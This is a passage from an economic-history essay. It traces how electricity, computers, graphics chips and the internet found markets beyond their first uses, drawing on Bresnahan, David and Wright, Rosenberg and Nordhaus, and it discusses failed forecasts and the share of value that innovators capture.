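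David and Wright attribute much of the delay to old factories. Owners couldn't profitably scrap a building full of shafts while it still worked, and they often added motors to the equipment they already had. Purchased electricity also became much cheaper only after about 1914. Factories bought the electricity for 36 per cent of their motor capacity in 1909 and 57 per cent in 1919, and generated the rest themselves. When investment boomed in the 1920s, firms could design new plants for unit drive from the start.

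David and Wright attribute the surge to changes in the labour market as well as to electricity. The war and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and relative to other prices, industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 per cent higher than a decade earlier. Employers chose workers more carefully and kept them longer. These changes coincided with the shift to unit drive, and David and Wright argue that the two reinforced each other, so it is hard to say how much of the 5 per cent came from electricity.

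Evidence from other countries is mixed. Productivity growth in Japanese manufacturing rose from 2.2 per cent a year in 1908–1920 to 4.3 per cent in the 1920s, while factories switched to electric motors. In Britain it rose from 0.6 per cent a year before the First World War to 1.9 per cent in 1924–1937. David and Wright see a common pattern in these increases. Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth*, assembled data on electricity use in manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, and found no general boost to productivity as electric power spread. If they are right, the American productivity surge depended more on American conditions than the standard account suggests.

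Much of this debate relies on industry totals because the original factory returns from the American census of manufacturing were destroyed. Will Damron's *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) instead uses reports on individual manufacturers in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926. Manufacturers that electrified increased their productivity and output relative to those that did not. This is good evidence that motors helped the factories that installed them, but it doesn't settle how much they helped the country as a whole, since some of the extra output may have replaced competitors' sales.

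Productivity took much longer to rise than sales did. Motor capacity in American factories grew from about 0.5 million horsepower in 1899 to 15.6 million in 1919, before productivity surged. Factory owners bought motors for cleanliness, convenience or a small saving on coal, and the larger gains came later. A technology's market can therefore grow quickly for decades while its effect on productivity remains hard to see.

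### Whether electricity was unusually general

Electricity is the standard example of a general-purpose technology, and its adoption record supports this. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, compared American electrification from 1894 to 1930 with the spread of information technology since 1971. They found that electricity spread faster and more evenly across sectors, even though its relative price fell much more slowly. A fast fall in price is evidently not enough for broad adoption. Adoption also depends on how many buyers can use the product once it is affordable, and nearly every factory already had machines that needed power.

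Electric motors replaced steam engines in American mills, but they also brought mechanical power to firms that had never used it. David and Wright describe small weaving workshops in Japan that could not afford steam engines but used electric motors to replace hand looms with power looms. Small match factories used motor-driven machines to survive competition from much larger firms.

Patent studies disagree about whether electricity was a general-purpose technology. In 2004, the economists Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas tested whether electrical inventions were unusually general, using 1920s patents owned by publicly traded companies. According to Petralia (2018), they rejected the hypothesis that electricity was a general-purpose technology. Petralia doubts that such measures capture what the theory means by the term. *Unravelling the Trail of a GPT* (2017) uses patent data from 1860 to 1930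 to characterise general-purpose technologies in a different way, and concludes that electricity does meet the criteria.

The patents Moser and Nicholas studied came from large companies and dated from about forty years after Pearl Street opened. By then much of the basic invention was over, and later patents may have covered refinements that mattered mainly to other electrical engineers. Patents also track spending on electricity only loosely, as they do for generative AI. A factory owner who rearranged the lathes to work more efficiently bought more power but had no reason to file a patent. The patent evidence fairly challenges the claim that electrical research led to unusually many inventions in other fields, but it has little bearing on whether electricity had many paying uses.

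### Household use and the size of the market

Homes adopted electricity mainly for lighting. Once a house was wired for lamps, appliances could use the same wires, and early electric irons could be plugged into a lamp socket. Irons and washing machines used power during the day, and refrigerators used it around the clock, so they added demand when lamps were off. The U.S. Census Bureau found that 78.7 per cent of occupied homes had electric light by 1940.

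Census figures for 1937 show what each group of customers bought and paid.

| Customers | Share of electricity | Share of revenue | Cents per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, except on farms | 16.7% | 33.5% | 4.32 |
| Small commercial customers | 17.2% | 27.5% | 3.43 |
| Large commercial customers, including factories | 52.5% | 27.9% | 1.14 |
| Farms | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.66 |
| Street lighting | 2.0% | 3.4% | 3.63 |
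| Railways | 6.4% | 2.6% | 0.88 |
| Other | 2.6% | 1.8% | 1.50 |

Large commercial customers took more than half of the electricity but provided little more than a quarter of the revenue, while homes took a sixth and provided a third. Homes paid a higher price partly because delivering power to thousands of houses costs more than delivering it in bulk to one factory, and partly because a large factory could generate its own electricity and a household couldn't. If everyone had paid the average price of 2.15 cents, the price for large customers would have nearly doubled, and many would probably have gone back to their own generators.

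Between 1902 and 1937, power companies' yearly revenue grew about 25-fold, to $2.2 billion, without adjusting for inflation. Public lighting, mostly street lamps, was one of the first uses of electricity. Revenue from it nearly quadrupled, from about $20 million to $74 million, but its share of the total fell from 23 per cent to 3 per cent. An industry limited to street lamps would have stayed small, though profitable in places. Revenue from indoor lighting is harder to measure because the 1937 figures divide sales by type of customer, and a household's bill covered both its lamps and its refrigerator. Homes, farms, small businesses and street lamps still provided about two-thirds of revenue in 1937, and many of those customers had first signed up for light.

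The later industrial uses therefore contributed mainly by making the system bigger and keeping it busier, rather than simply by replacing lighting as the source of revenue. Factories, other large customers and railways took nearly 60 per cent of the power in 1937. Without them, the companies would have run smaller, less efficient generators that stood idle for more of the day. Light and household power would have cost more, and fewer people would have bought them. Lighting paid for the first stations and wires, but the market's eventual size probably depended more on the system that all the uses shared than on any single use.

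## How computers found larger markets than scientific calculation

Edison's company began with lighting, but it knew early on that factories needed power and sought them as customers. The people who built the first electronic computers wanted to solve equations and had much less idea who their largest customers would be. Offices later spent more on computers than laboratories did, but they began buying them only after armed forces and scientists had paid for the basic design.

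### What an inventor can know in advance

Bresnahan (2012), in *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse*, models the decision to invent something that may later have other uses. Inventors usually know what the work will cost and what their own intended use is worth. It is much harder for them to know whether another industry could use the invention, because that depends on other people's problems and often on things those people have yet to invent. Bresnahan calls this entrepreneurial knowledge and measures it as a probability, $k$. In slightly simplified notation, the inventor's expected gain is

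$$G = V_1 + \lambda k V_2 - r$$

where $V_1$ is what the known use will earn, $r$ is the cost of development, $V_2$ is the extra value of a later use, and $\lambda$ is the share of that extra value the inventor would collect. The later use counts only in proportion to $k$. If the inventor has never thought of it, $k$ is zero and the later use counts for nothing, however large $V_2$ is.

Suppose a computer costs 10 to develop and is worth 12 to scientists. Offices could get another 100 from it, after paying for their own software and reorganisation, but nobody knows this yet. Scientific use alone gives a gain of 2, so someone builds the machine. Office managers can then experiment with a working computer and find the use worth 100. If the computer were worth only 8 to scientists, the inventor would expect to lose 2 and wouldn't build it. Offices would have no computer to experiment with, and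 a total value of 108 would go unrealised.

The example is an extreme case because $k$ is exactly zero. With science worth 8, an inventor who could collect all of the office value would go ahead if the chance of finding that use were above 2 per cent. One who could collect only a quarter of it would need a chance above 8 per cent. A stronger patent, which raises $\lambda$, therefore helps an inventor who has some idea of the later use. It doesn't help one who has none, a case Bresnahan compares to "pushing on a rope". It may even do harm, because whoever discovers the office use must then give the inventor more of the proceeds.

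The loss may also be temporary. If development later cost 7 instead of 10, a scientific use worth 8 would be enough to get the computer built. Bresnahan's argument is often that invention comes too late, rather than never.

An inventor who knows enough about later uses can build the general technology first and invite others to apply it, which Bresnahan calls a planned initiative. In technological convergence, several industries first solve their own problems separately, and someone then notices that the solutions share a component and starts making it for all of them. Bresnahan takes this idea from the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg, who wrote about machine tools in 1963. In an inversion, buyers with a less valuable use pay for a technology before anyone knows its most valuable use, as in the example of the computer worth 12 to scientists and 100 to offices.

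For later uses of a technology to outgrow the first, the first must be valuable enough to cover the cost of development. Beyond that, the size of the first use is a poor guide to how large the market will become.

### From artillery tables to office accounts

*Military Roots*, a chapter of the book *Creating the Computer*, describes military users who valued fast calculation enough to pay for it. In the 1930s the US War Department funded much of the work on differential analysers, machines that solved certain equations by modelling them with moving parts and electrical signals. The Army used one to calculate firing tables for artillery. The US Navy wanted to break codes faster than punched-card machines could. In 1942 the German navy changed its Enigma cipher machine, which multiplied the possible keys by 26, and work that had taken British codebreakers a day now took a month. They began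 experimenting with electronics to speed up the work.

During World War II, J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly built ENIAC, an electronic computer, at the University of Pennsylvania with Army money. Designers of the hydrogen bomb soon had even harder calculations to do. In Bresnahan's terms, $k$ was high for all this work, because the scientists knew which calculations they wanted and many of them also understood the electronics.

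IBM knew a great deal about office work because it had about 90 per cent of the American market for punched-card machines, which sorted and added up business records stored as holes in cards. But it spent its research money overwhelmingly on mechanical and electromechanical devices. In the late 1930s IBM did help the Harvard physicist Howard Aiken build a large calculating machine, but it was for physics and used parts IBM already made. Aiken had gone to IBM only after Monroe, a calculator company, turned him down.

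A few people saw the business use of computers soon after ENIAC. Eckert and Mauchly founded a company to sell computers before there was a commercial market for them. According to History of Computer Communications' *The Entrance of IBM*, IBM's head, Thomas Watson Sr., learned in September 1947 that Eckert and Mauchly had a contract to supply the UNIVAC computer to the insurer Prudential. He was furious and ordered his engineers to design something better. They proposed storing data on magnetic tape, but Watson insisted on punched cards, and the project stopped. The office use was hidden when the Army paid for ENIAC, but not for long afterwards. This fits the model well, because once a working computer existed, people outside science could judge what one might do for them.

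IBM finally entered the market because of the Korean War. Two of its staff, James Birkenstock and Cuthbert Hurd, studied what the government needed and recommended a general-purpose scientific computer, the Defense Calculator. They thought they could find customers for 30 machines. They estimated that the design and prototype would cost $3 million and the whole programme three to four times that. When production cost more than planned, IBM doubled the rent. Customers paid it, which amazed Watson's son, Thomas Watson Jr. These buyers evidently cared much less about price than later computer buyers did, judging by the demand estimates discussed earlier.

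The machine went on the market as the IBM 701. CED Magic's *IBM 701* lists 19 installations over three years, each rented for about $15,000 a month. Even if all 19 had been in use for the full three years, rent would have totalled only about $10.3 million, compared with an estimated programme cost of $9 million to $12 million. The scientific and military market for the machine was therefore only about large enough to pay for its development.

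IBM then adapted its computers to business. In 1953 it announced the 702, a business version of the 701, and the 650, a smaller machine for punched-card customers who were wary of a big change. IBM eventually made nearly 2,000 of the 650, about a hundred for every 701. Some went to universities and engineers, so the ratio exaggerates the difference between business and scientific demand. But the 650 sold to many organisations that would never have rented a 701.

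Office work was harder to computerise than physics, where an equation already provides most of the program. A firm that wants a computer to handle customer credit must first work out what its clerks do, including how they handle exceptions, and then decide what they should do instead. Bresnahan credits IBM with making this co-invention less risky. A customer could start with a simple program that recorded who owed what. If that worked, the customer could add a program that helped decide who should get credit, and rent more storage or a larger computer while keeping its earlier work. IBM also supplied software and support, much as Detroit Edison had supplied engineers along with its motors.

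IBM's general business computer was a planned initiative. By the mid-1950s IBM knew both what computers could do and what its customers needed, so it could invest in the machine before most of the applications existed. Computers had gone through an inversion a few years earlier, when no single firm knew both.

Many other companies tried to build a business computer at the same time, and nobody knew beforehand what a good one looked like. They could try partly because the basic ideas were open to all. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted anyone to be able to use the stored-program design, in which a computer holds its instructions in memory and can switch tasks without rewiring. Eckert and Mauchly filed patents based on ENIAC, but a court overturned them in 1973.

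Minicomputers, which were smaller and cheaper than IBM's mainframes, suggest what the computer industry might have been like without office customers. Engineers made and sold them mainly to other engineers and scientists, who needed little help finding uses. Bresnahan argues that over the second half of the twentieth century, willingness to pay for computers was significantly lower in science than in commerce. He bases this on the industry's history rather than a breakdown of sales, so the evidence is stronger for the direction of the difference than for its size.

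Technical users were a smaller market, but for a second time they paid for computers that offices later wanted. *Reallocating innovative resources around growth bottlenecks* (Bresnahan and Yin, 2010) describes how rivals found it almost impossible to challenge IBM directly for its business customers. Minicomputers and workstations (powerful desktop machines for engineers) improved while serving other buyers, until they could compete for IBM's customers too.

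### Hobby computers become office tools

The personal computer began as a kit for hobbyists in the mid-1970s. Its makers had many ideas about how people would use it. Ed Roberts, who founded the commercial industry, expected growth to come from inventory and accounting for small businesses, which was roughly what mainframes already did for large ones. In 1977 Paul Allen, a founder of Microsoft, described the typical user as someone who contributed innovation and expertise, rather than simply running other people's programs.

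In 1978 Apple promoted the Apple II for games, teaching, household budgets and simple bookkeeping. Apple also promised that the computer would one day monitor the heating and the burglar alarm, and switch lights on and off to make an empty house look occupied. People bought computers for games and teaching straight away. Home finance took a decade or more to reach a mass market, and burglar alarms never became an important reason to buy a personal computer.

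The design of the Apple II reflected these expectations. It had colour, which game developers liked, but its screen showed only 40 characters across, which was awkward for letters and tables of figures. The other leading type of machine ran the CP/M operating system, whose sellers left others to work out what the computers were for. In one survey, "statistics" and "economics research" were among the top uses of CP/M machines.

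Outsiders wrote the programs that brought personal computers into offices. Michael Shrayer wrote an early word processor, Electric Pencil, because he needed to print manuals for his other software. Seymour Rubinstein then sold a more successful one, WordStar, for office users. VisiCalc, released for the Apple II in 1979, was the first spreadsheet. When a user changed one number in a table, the program recalculated every figure that depended on it. An accountant could try different sales figures in a budget without reworking the whole page by hand.

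Roberts and Apple both mentioned bookkeeping as a business use, but they lacked a program that would make an office worker want her own computer. Hobbyists and home users had bought hundreds of thousands of machines, so anyone who wrote such a program already had customers for it. Apple II and CP/M computers were open to outside software, so other developers could write programs like VisiCalc and WordStar whether or not the hardware makers had thought of them.

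Many people were experimenting with small computers, so another group might have reached the office market by a different path, and Bresnahan does not conclude that the hobbyists were necessary. Some computing markets also did not need an inversion. Apple was able to plan its music player and smartphone because a company can forecast demand for songs and games much more easily than how a new tool will change office work.

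### What forecasters expected and what was sold

The best-known forecast about computers, that there was a world market for about five of them, is almost certainly a misquotation. Different versions attribute it to Thomas Watson Sr. or Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM and date it to 1943 or 1958. The economics blog Freakonomics cites the *Yale Book of Quotations*, which quotes an IBM source tracing the story to a stockholders' meeting on 28 April 1953. Watson Jr. told the meeting that orders for one model, the 701, had exceeded expectations. IBM had taken its plans for the machine to some 20 organisations on a single sales trip, expecting five orders, and had come home with 18.

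His father did underrate electronic computers, but for a different reason. According to the son, Watson Sr. thought they were entirely separate from punched-card machines, so he didn't expect them to affect IBM's main business.

Some genuine forecasts were nearly as low as the false one. Sciencebase's *Predictive text* (2015) quotes Sir Charles Darwin, the naturalist's grandson and head of Britain's National Physical Laboratory, who thought in 1946 that one machine might be enough for the whole country. People also often credit Aiken with saying that a handful of computers would serve the United States. Cohen's *Howard Aiken on the number of computers needed for the nation* (1998) cites documents confirming that he once said one or two would be enough, but he was referring to a special kind of use.

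| Date | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Darwin: one machine might serve all of Britain | Britain had several by the early 1950s |
| 1950 | Prevailing opinion, as *Business Week* reported it in 1963: eight or ten large machines would be enough | IBM alone installed 19 of its 701s |
| Early in the Korean War | IBM staff: customers for 30 Defense Calculators | 19 installed |
| By April 1953 | IBM: five orders from a tour of about 20 organisations | 18 orders |

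IBM's forecasts for the 701 were fairly close. One was too low by a factor of less than four, and another was too high. Both concerned a particular machine and customers whom IBM could visit. The forecasts for computers in general were much less accurate because they left out better machines and uses that didn't exist yet. Surveying known customers would not have revealed how much accountants would use spreadsheet programs, which nobody had written yet.

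By the early 1960s the computer market was growing faster than most experts had predicted. Halacy (1962), in *Computers*, an introduction for general readers, put computer sales at $1 billion in 1960 and the American market for computers and related equipment at just under $3 billion in 1962. The two figures may not cover exactly the same goods, but growth was still very rapid. Halacy reported a prediction of $5 billion by 1965, but warned that all expert predictions so far had been "extremely conservative".

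In 1956, when UNIVAC and IBM were already selling computers to businesses, Aiken made a remark that is harder to excuse than his estimate of one or two machines. He said that if a machine for solving differential equations turned out to have the same basic logic as one for department-store bills, it would be "the most amazing coincidence that I have ever encountered". Aiken knew as much about computers as almost anyone, but he still thought of them as instruments for science.

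### When a low forecast is a reasonable one

Rosenberg argues in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* that many of these forecasts were sensible judgements about the computer as it then was. ENIAC filled a huge room and contained about 18,000 vacuum tubes, glass devices that burned out like light bulbs. If each tube had a one in 10,000 chance of failing on a given day, all 18,000 would survive the day only about one time in six. There wasn't a large market for a machine like that. The forecasters' mistake was to assume that computers would stay that way, when they were about to become vastly smaller, faster and more reliable.

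Experts made a similar mistake about jet engines. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that a gas turbine for aircraft was impractical because it would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, compared with just over 1 pound for piston engines. Within a year, the British were running a turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

Sometimes the missing improvement is in a different technology. Charles Townes, who won a Nobel Prize for research on the laser, recalled that patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the telephone company's research laboratory, at first refused to patent it, saying that light waves had never mattered to communications. That was true, and a laser was of little use for telephone calls without glass fibre clear enough to carry its light a long way. Such fibre didn't exist in the early 1960s, so the lawyers would have had to foresee it to see the laser's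 value. The best transatlantic cable in 1966 carried 138 conversations at once, while the first fibre-optic one, installed in 1988, could carry 40,000.

In other cases, people judged a new technology by the one it resembled. Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 telephone patent described the invention as an improvement in telegraphy. Western Union, the telegraph company, declined to buy it for $100,000. Guglielmo Marconi expected radio to carry private messages to places that wires couldn't reach, such as ships, so his likely customers were navies, steamship companies and newspapers. When someone proposed public broadcasting, a man who later became a leader of the industry could think of only one regular use for it, Sunday sermons. That was the only time one person regularly addressed a mass audience.

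The transistor, the tiny switch that later replaced vacuum tubes in computers, attracted so little attention at first that *The New York Times* announced it in a radio news column on an inside page. The column suggested that it might improve hearing aids. Transistors were indeed used in hearing aids, but nearly all of their market came from other uses.

Some people did foresee large new uses. David Sarnoff, who later led the radio company RCA, imagined a receiver in every household for news and music while Marconi was still thinking about radio for ships. But even a correct vision may not be enough, as the video recorder shows. American companies first designed it for television stations, although some of their developers knew that the home market could be much larger. Japanese firms had the same idea and believed, from their manufacturing experience, that they could make the machine cheap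 enough for homes. They did so through thousands of small improvements.

Rosenberg said at a conference in 1994 that the future of most major inventions had been "obviously not obvious" to people at the time, according to Stanford University News Service's *Humans not great at assessing new technology, economist says*. He acknowledged choosing his examples from the most important innovations of the twentieth century. They are good evidence that a product can find a huge market even if people first have a narrow and mistaken idea of its use, but they don't show how often low expectations for a technology prove correct, because Rosenberg left those cases out.

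### Knowing that a machine is general

Many people expected computers to be useful for almost everything. The mathematical basis for this view dates from 1936, before the machines were built, when the British mathematician Alan Turing described an abstract machine that could, in principle, carry out any logical operation that can be mechanised, on symbols as well as numbers. After the first public demonstration of ENIAC, the press imagined computers predicting the weather and uncovering how genetics works. In *Computers*, Thomas (1965) predicted that all businesses and most individuals would one day use them.

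Halacy's book contains many such predictions, including a single credit card for food, rent and other bills, with a central computer tracking the balance, and computers that would help doctors make diagnoses. Halacy also hoped for a worldwide computer that would take in all recorded history and print out the best plan for humanity. Some of these ideas later made a great deal of money, but an investor in 1962 could not have reliably told which ones would.

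Bresnahan acknowledges the early forecasts that computers would be useful for everything, but doesn't count them as entrepreneurial knowledge because they didn't guide investment. He draws on a distinction made by Grace Hopper, a pioneer of programming, between thinking a computer is a good idea and building one that solves a problem. "Businesses will use computers" is true, but an engineer can't use it to decide how much memory to include, and a salesman can't use it to decide whom to visit. They can if they know that an insurer needs to update a million policies a month and that its cards take too long to read. The 701 also relied on punched cards, so it was slower than UNIVAC at getting data in and out. This made it a poor fit for office work, even though it calculated much faster.

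Someone can be confident that a technology is general without knowing where its revenue will come from. A reader who accepted Turing's 1936 paper would have been right about what computers could do, but would have had no particular reason to start a spreadsheet company, even when the hardware became available 40 years later.

### Graphics chips

Graphics chips went through a similar change much more recently. A computer running a video game must calculate the colours of millions of points on a screen many times a second. Nvidia and its competitors designed chips that do many of these small calculations at once, and gamers paid for their development. Training a neural network, the kind of program behind current AI, also consists mostly of simple multiplications and additions that a chip can do at the same time.

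Gaming was the first large market for Nvidia's graphics chips. In 2007 the company released CUDA, software that let programmers use the chips for other kinds of calculation, with scientists and engineers among the intended users. Nvidia was deliberately investing in uses it could only partly foresee. In 2012 researchers at the University of Toronto used two of its gaming cards to train AlexNet, a neural network that recognised objects in photographs far better than earlier programs. Gaming sales had paid for the chips, and researchers outside the company showed how valuable one of their other uses was.

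AI now brings in most of Nvidia's revenue. The company reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres, mainly for AI. All its other business brought in about $8.2 billion, or 7 per cent, according to *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026). A year earlier, gaming had brought in $4.3 billion of a total of $57 billion, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's GeForce RTX and RTX AI PC revenue hits $4.3 billion*. Revenue outside data centres grew by about 40 per cent over the year, so the older markets together were still expanding, although they had become a small part of the company.

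Nvidia's revenue is concentrated in one product line. Data centres account for 93 per cent of it, which gives an effective number of about 1.2. As with OpenAI's Codex, though, revenue by product is a poor guide to revenue by use, because the same chips can run a chatbot or search for new drugs. Nvidia also doesn't report how much of its data-centre revenue comes from training models and how much from running them for users. Its sales are strong evidence that the market for AI computing has far outgrown the market for games, but they don't show whether the uses behind that demand will earn enough to keep paying for the chips.

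## How the internet became widely used while a few uses brought in most revenue

Nvidia earns more when people find new uses for its chips, because each use requires more of them. New uses of the internet rarely produced revenue so directly. People started using it for email, news, maps and schoolwork, and most of these uses cost them nothing beyond the monthly connection fee. To earn more than that fee, a company had to charge someone other than the user or sell something else.

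### From research network to shops and advertisements

The US Defense Department paid for the internet's ancestor, ARPANET, which linked four research sites in 1969 so that scientists could use each other's computers. Ray Tomlinson sent the first email between two machines on ARPANET in 1971, and within a few years email made up most of the traffic. In the mid-1980s the US National Science Foundation built a larger network, NSFNET, for universities. Its rules kept out most commercial traffic until 1995, when private companies took over.

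By then Tim Berners-Lee, a computer scientist at the CERN physics laboratory, had created the World Wide Web to help researchers share documents. The Mosaic browser made the web easier to use from 1993. Banner advertisements followed in 1994, and Amazon opened its online bookshop in 1995.

Coffman and Odlyzko (2001), in *Growth of the Internet*, compiled traffic figures for US backbones, the long-distance lines that connect local networks. NSFNET carried 1 terabyte (a trillion bytes) a month at the end of 1990 and 16 at the end of 1994, so traffic doubled every year on average. Backbone traffic then grew about ninetyfold in two years, to 1,500 terabytes a month at the end of 1996. It then returned to roughly doubling each year and reached between 20,000 and 35,000 terabytes a month at the end of 2000.

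### Forecasts that were too high and forecasts that were too early

Many people in the industry believed that the burst of traffic growth in 1995 and 1996 had never ended. Odlyzko (2010), in *off-topic*, a post to a mailing list for network engineers, quoted an April 1998 US Commerce Department paper. The paper credited UUNET, one of the largest backbone companies, with the estimate that traffic doubled every 100 days. In September 2000 UUNET's chief operating officer was still saying that usage had doubled every three months for five years.

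Coffman and Odlyzko tested the claim with simple arithmetic. Traffic that doubles every three months grows sixteenfold each year. At that rate, NSFNET's traffic at the end of 1994 would have grown to about 250 million terabytes a month by the end of 2000. That is at least 7,000 times the actual traffic. Each of 150 million American users would have had to receive 5 megabits per second, day and night, when most had dial-up modems limited to about 0.05. Even in the mid-2020s, roughly 120 million American home connections, using about 700 gigabytes a month each, carried only about a third of the 250 million terabytes.

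Forecasts of sales were much closer. In 1999 the research firm Forrester made two well-known ones for the United States in 2004.

| | Forecast for 2004 | Actual figure for 2004 | Year sales passed the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online retail | $184 billion | about $70 billion | 2011 |
| Internet advertising | $22 billion | $9.6 billion | 2008 |

The advertising figures come from IAB and PwC's *Internet Advertising Revenue Report* (2026), an industry survey, and the retail figures come from the Census Bureau. Forrester's retail forecast was somewhat more accurate than it looks, because it also counted travel bookings, which the Census Bureau leaves out.

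Both sales forecasts were too high by a factor of two to three, but they were mainly too early, and the market eventually grew far beyond them. The traffic claim, by contrast, was wrong about past growth, which people could have checked. In March 2000, the chairman of the London Internet Exchange, where networks pass traffic to each other, said that its traffic doubled about every hundred days. The exchange's own statistics showed that doubling took more than 200 days.

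Online shopping slowly became a large part of retail. FRED's *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales* (2026), a Census Bureau series, puts it at 0.6 per cent of US retail sales at the end of 1999 and 1.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2003. It reached nearly 18 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *eCommerce Captures Nearly a Third of US Retail Sales Growth* (2026). Online sales were still growing almost twice as fast as total retail sales, at 10.4 per cent a year against 5.6 per cent.

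### Where the money came from

At first most internet revenue came from access fees, which were small. Coffman and Odlyzko estimated that American households paid at most $15 billion for internet access in 2000, and that households and businesses together paid under $25 billion. The whole telephone industry took in about $300 billion. Mobile phone service brought in $49 billion of that, although it carried only about 1,500 terabytes a month. Mobile customers paid between 25 and 45 times as much per unit of data as internet customers. They evidently placed a high value on short calls away from home, which used very little capacity.

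The main sources of revenue are now much larger, and a few sellers dominate each of them.

| Source | Size | Largest sellers |
|---|---|---|
| US home internet access | roughly $100 billion a year | Comcast and Charter serve about half of connected homes |
| US internet advertising | $294.6 billion in 2025 | ten companies take 84.1% |
| US online retail | $1.23 trillion in 2025 | Amazon handles about 40% |
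| Cloud infrastructure, worldwide | about $107 billion in the third quarter of 2025 | Amazon, Microsoft and Google take over 60% |

The access figure is a rough estimate that assumes about 120 million home connections at $70 a month. The cloud figures are estimates by Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, and cover computers that businesses rent over the internet.

The retail total is the sum of the four quarters that the Census Bureau (2026) published. Online sales have kept rising, reaching $347.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Online Retail Sales Hit $347.3 Billion as Q3 Growth Slows* (2026). But the retail total isn't comparable with the other figures. When someone buys a $50 sweater online, most of the money goes to the people who made, stored and delivered it, and the shopper might have bought the same sweater in a shop. Some of the $50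 may also pay for advertising, so adding retail sales to advertising revenue would count that money twice.

Of the three American markets in the table, online advertising is the largest in which buyers pay mostly for something on the internet itself. It has grown about fortyfold since 2003, partly by taking revenue from older media. American newspapers' advertising revenue fell from about $49 billion in 2005 to under $10 billion in 2020.

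The largest advertising companies have also increased their share of revenue. The top ten had 76.8 per cent in 2022, and companies outside the top 25 now share 7.5 per cent. Search advertising brought in $114.2 billion in 2025 and social media advertising $117.7 billion. IAB and PwC's categories overlap, however, since a video advertisement on Instagram is both video and social media. Marketing Dive reports a forecast that Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, will pass Google in advertising revenue in 2026.

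All these shares measure how few sellers there are, but a few sellers can serve many uses. Google, for example, sells advertisements beside searches about almost anything.

### Why advertising can pay for thousands of free uses

The price of a search advertisement depends on what the advertiser can sell, rather than on how useful the search is. If an insurer makes $400 from each new customer, and one in twenty people who click on its advertisement buys a policy, a click is worth up to $20 to the insurer. A search for the date of the Battle of Hastings may be just as useful to the person making it as a search for insurance, but no advertiser will pay much to appear beside it.

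Suppose that out of 1,000 searches, 40 are for things people might buy, and these lead to ten ad clicks, for which advertisers pay an average of $2 each. The search company earns $20, or an average of 2 cents per search, and the other 960 searches earn nothing. The company still has to answer those 960 well, because people want one search engine that answers everything. If it couldn't handle history questions, many of them would search for insurance elsewhere too.

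The company usually does better by making search free for everyone and charging the few businesses that have a strong reason to pay. One more search costs it very little. Charging for the 960 searches would be difficult because a typical answer might be worth only a few cents to the person asking, which is hardly worth the trouble of paying, and a competitor could offer the same answer free. Selling ads also gave the company a good reason to predict who would click on what, which made advertising an early market for machine learning.

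The effective number of uses can understate how much a company's revenue depends on uses that earn nothing. If we count advertising as one use, a search company that earns all its revenue from it has an effective number of 1, the same as a firm that sells a single drug. But the search company would lose much of its revenue if people stopped using it for purposes that earn nothing. Lamps and motors similarly shared a power station, although factory owners, unlike the search company's users, paid for what they used.

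### Why most businesses stopped at email

Businesses also adopted the internet widely, but few used it to change how they worked. In a 2005 paper summarised by Agrawal and colleagues, Chris Forman, Avi Goldfarb and Shane Greenstein studied internet use in 2000 at 86,879 American business establishments, which are single sites such as factories or offices. The data covered establishments with at least 100 employees. *Digital Dispersion* (2002), a related study by the same economists using the same data, found that about 89 per cent used the internet for basic purposes such as email and browsing. Only about 13 per cent used it in ways that changed their work, for example by linking orders, stock and accounts in one system.

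Sites in large cities were more likely to adopt the advanced systems but somewhat less likely to adopt email and browsing. Email needs little expertise, and it helps most when customers and suppliers are far away. A system that connects departments within one building doesn't help with distance, and installing it takes specialists, who are easier to find in cities. Adoption of advanced systems that connected a site to outside firms or customers didn't differ consistently between cities and the countryside, presumably because the greater benefit in the countryside roughly offset the greater supply of specialists in cities.

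The advanced systems were expensive mainly because of co-invention. Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2000), in *Beyond Computation*, cite a survey of companies installing enterprise resource planning systems, which link a firm's orders, stock and accounts. The typical start-up cost was $20.5 million. Computer hardware accounted for less than 4 per cent, and software licences and development for another 16 per cent. Most of the rest was spent on designing new ways of working and training people to follow them. Factory owners had similarly needed new buildings and layouts to get the most out of electric motors.

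A large firm could spread such a cost over many sites and could often use programmers it already employed. A small firm had to do without or hire outsiders, who were easier to hire in a city. Firms that went ahead sometimes had to wait years for a return. Agrawal and colleagues cite research showing that measured productivity tends to fall in the first years after a firm invests in information technology and to rise only later.

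Besides money and skill, existing business relationships could be an obstacle. American insurers could sell policies through a website, but many relied on independent agents who also sold competitors' policies. If an insurer paid for a system that found new customers, an agent could use it to sell those customers a competitor's policy. Insurers that owned their sales agencies adopted the internet faster. For the others, co-invention meant renegotiating their relationships with agents as well as writing software.

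### What users gain and what sellers keep

Value capture is the part of a technology's total benefit that its sellers receive as revenue or profit. Competition usually keeps it low, because rivals copy good ideas and prices fall. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus compared profits above the normal return on capital with the gains from rising productivity in American business outside farming between 1948 and 2001. He estimated that innovators kept about 2.2 per cent of the total benefit. They captured around 7 per cent at first, and this extra profit then shrank by about a fifth each year.

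Nordhaus's estimate is an average inferred from national data, so it doesn't show what share of the benefit any particular company will keep. It also measures extra profit rather than sales. A technology worth $100 billion a year to society might add $2.2 billion to innovators' profits while its sellers take in $10 billion or $80 billion in revenue. Multiplying AI's expected benefit by 2.2 per cent would therefore not give the size of its market.

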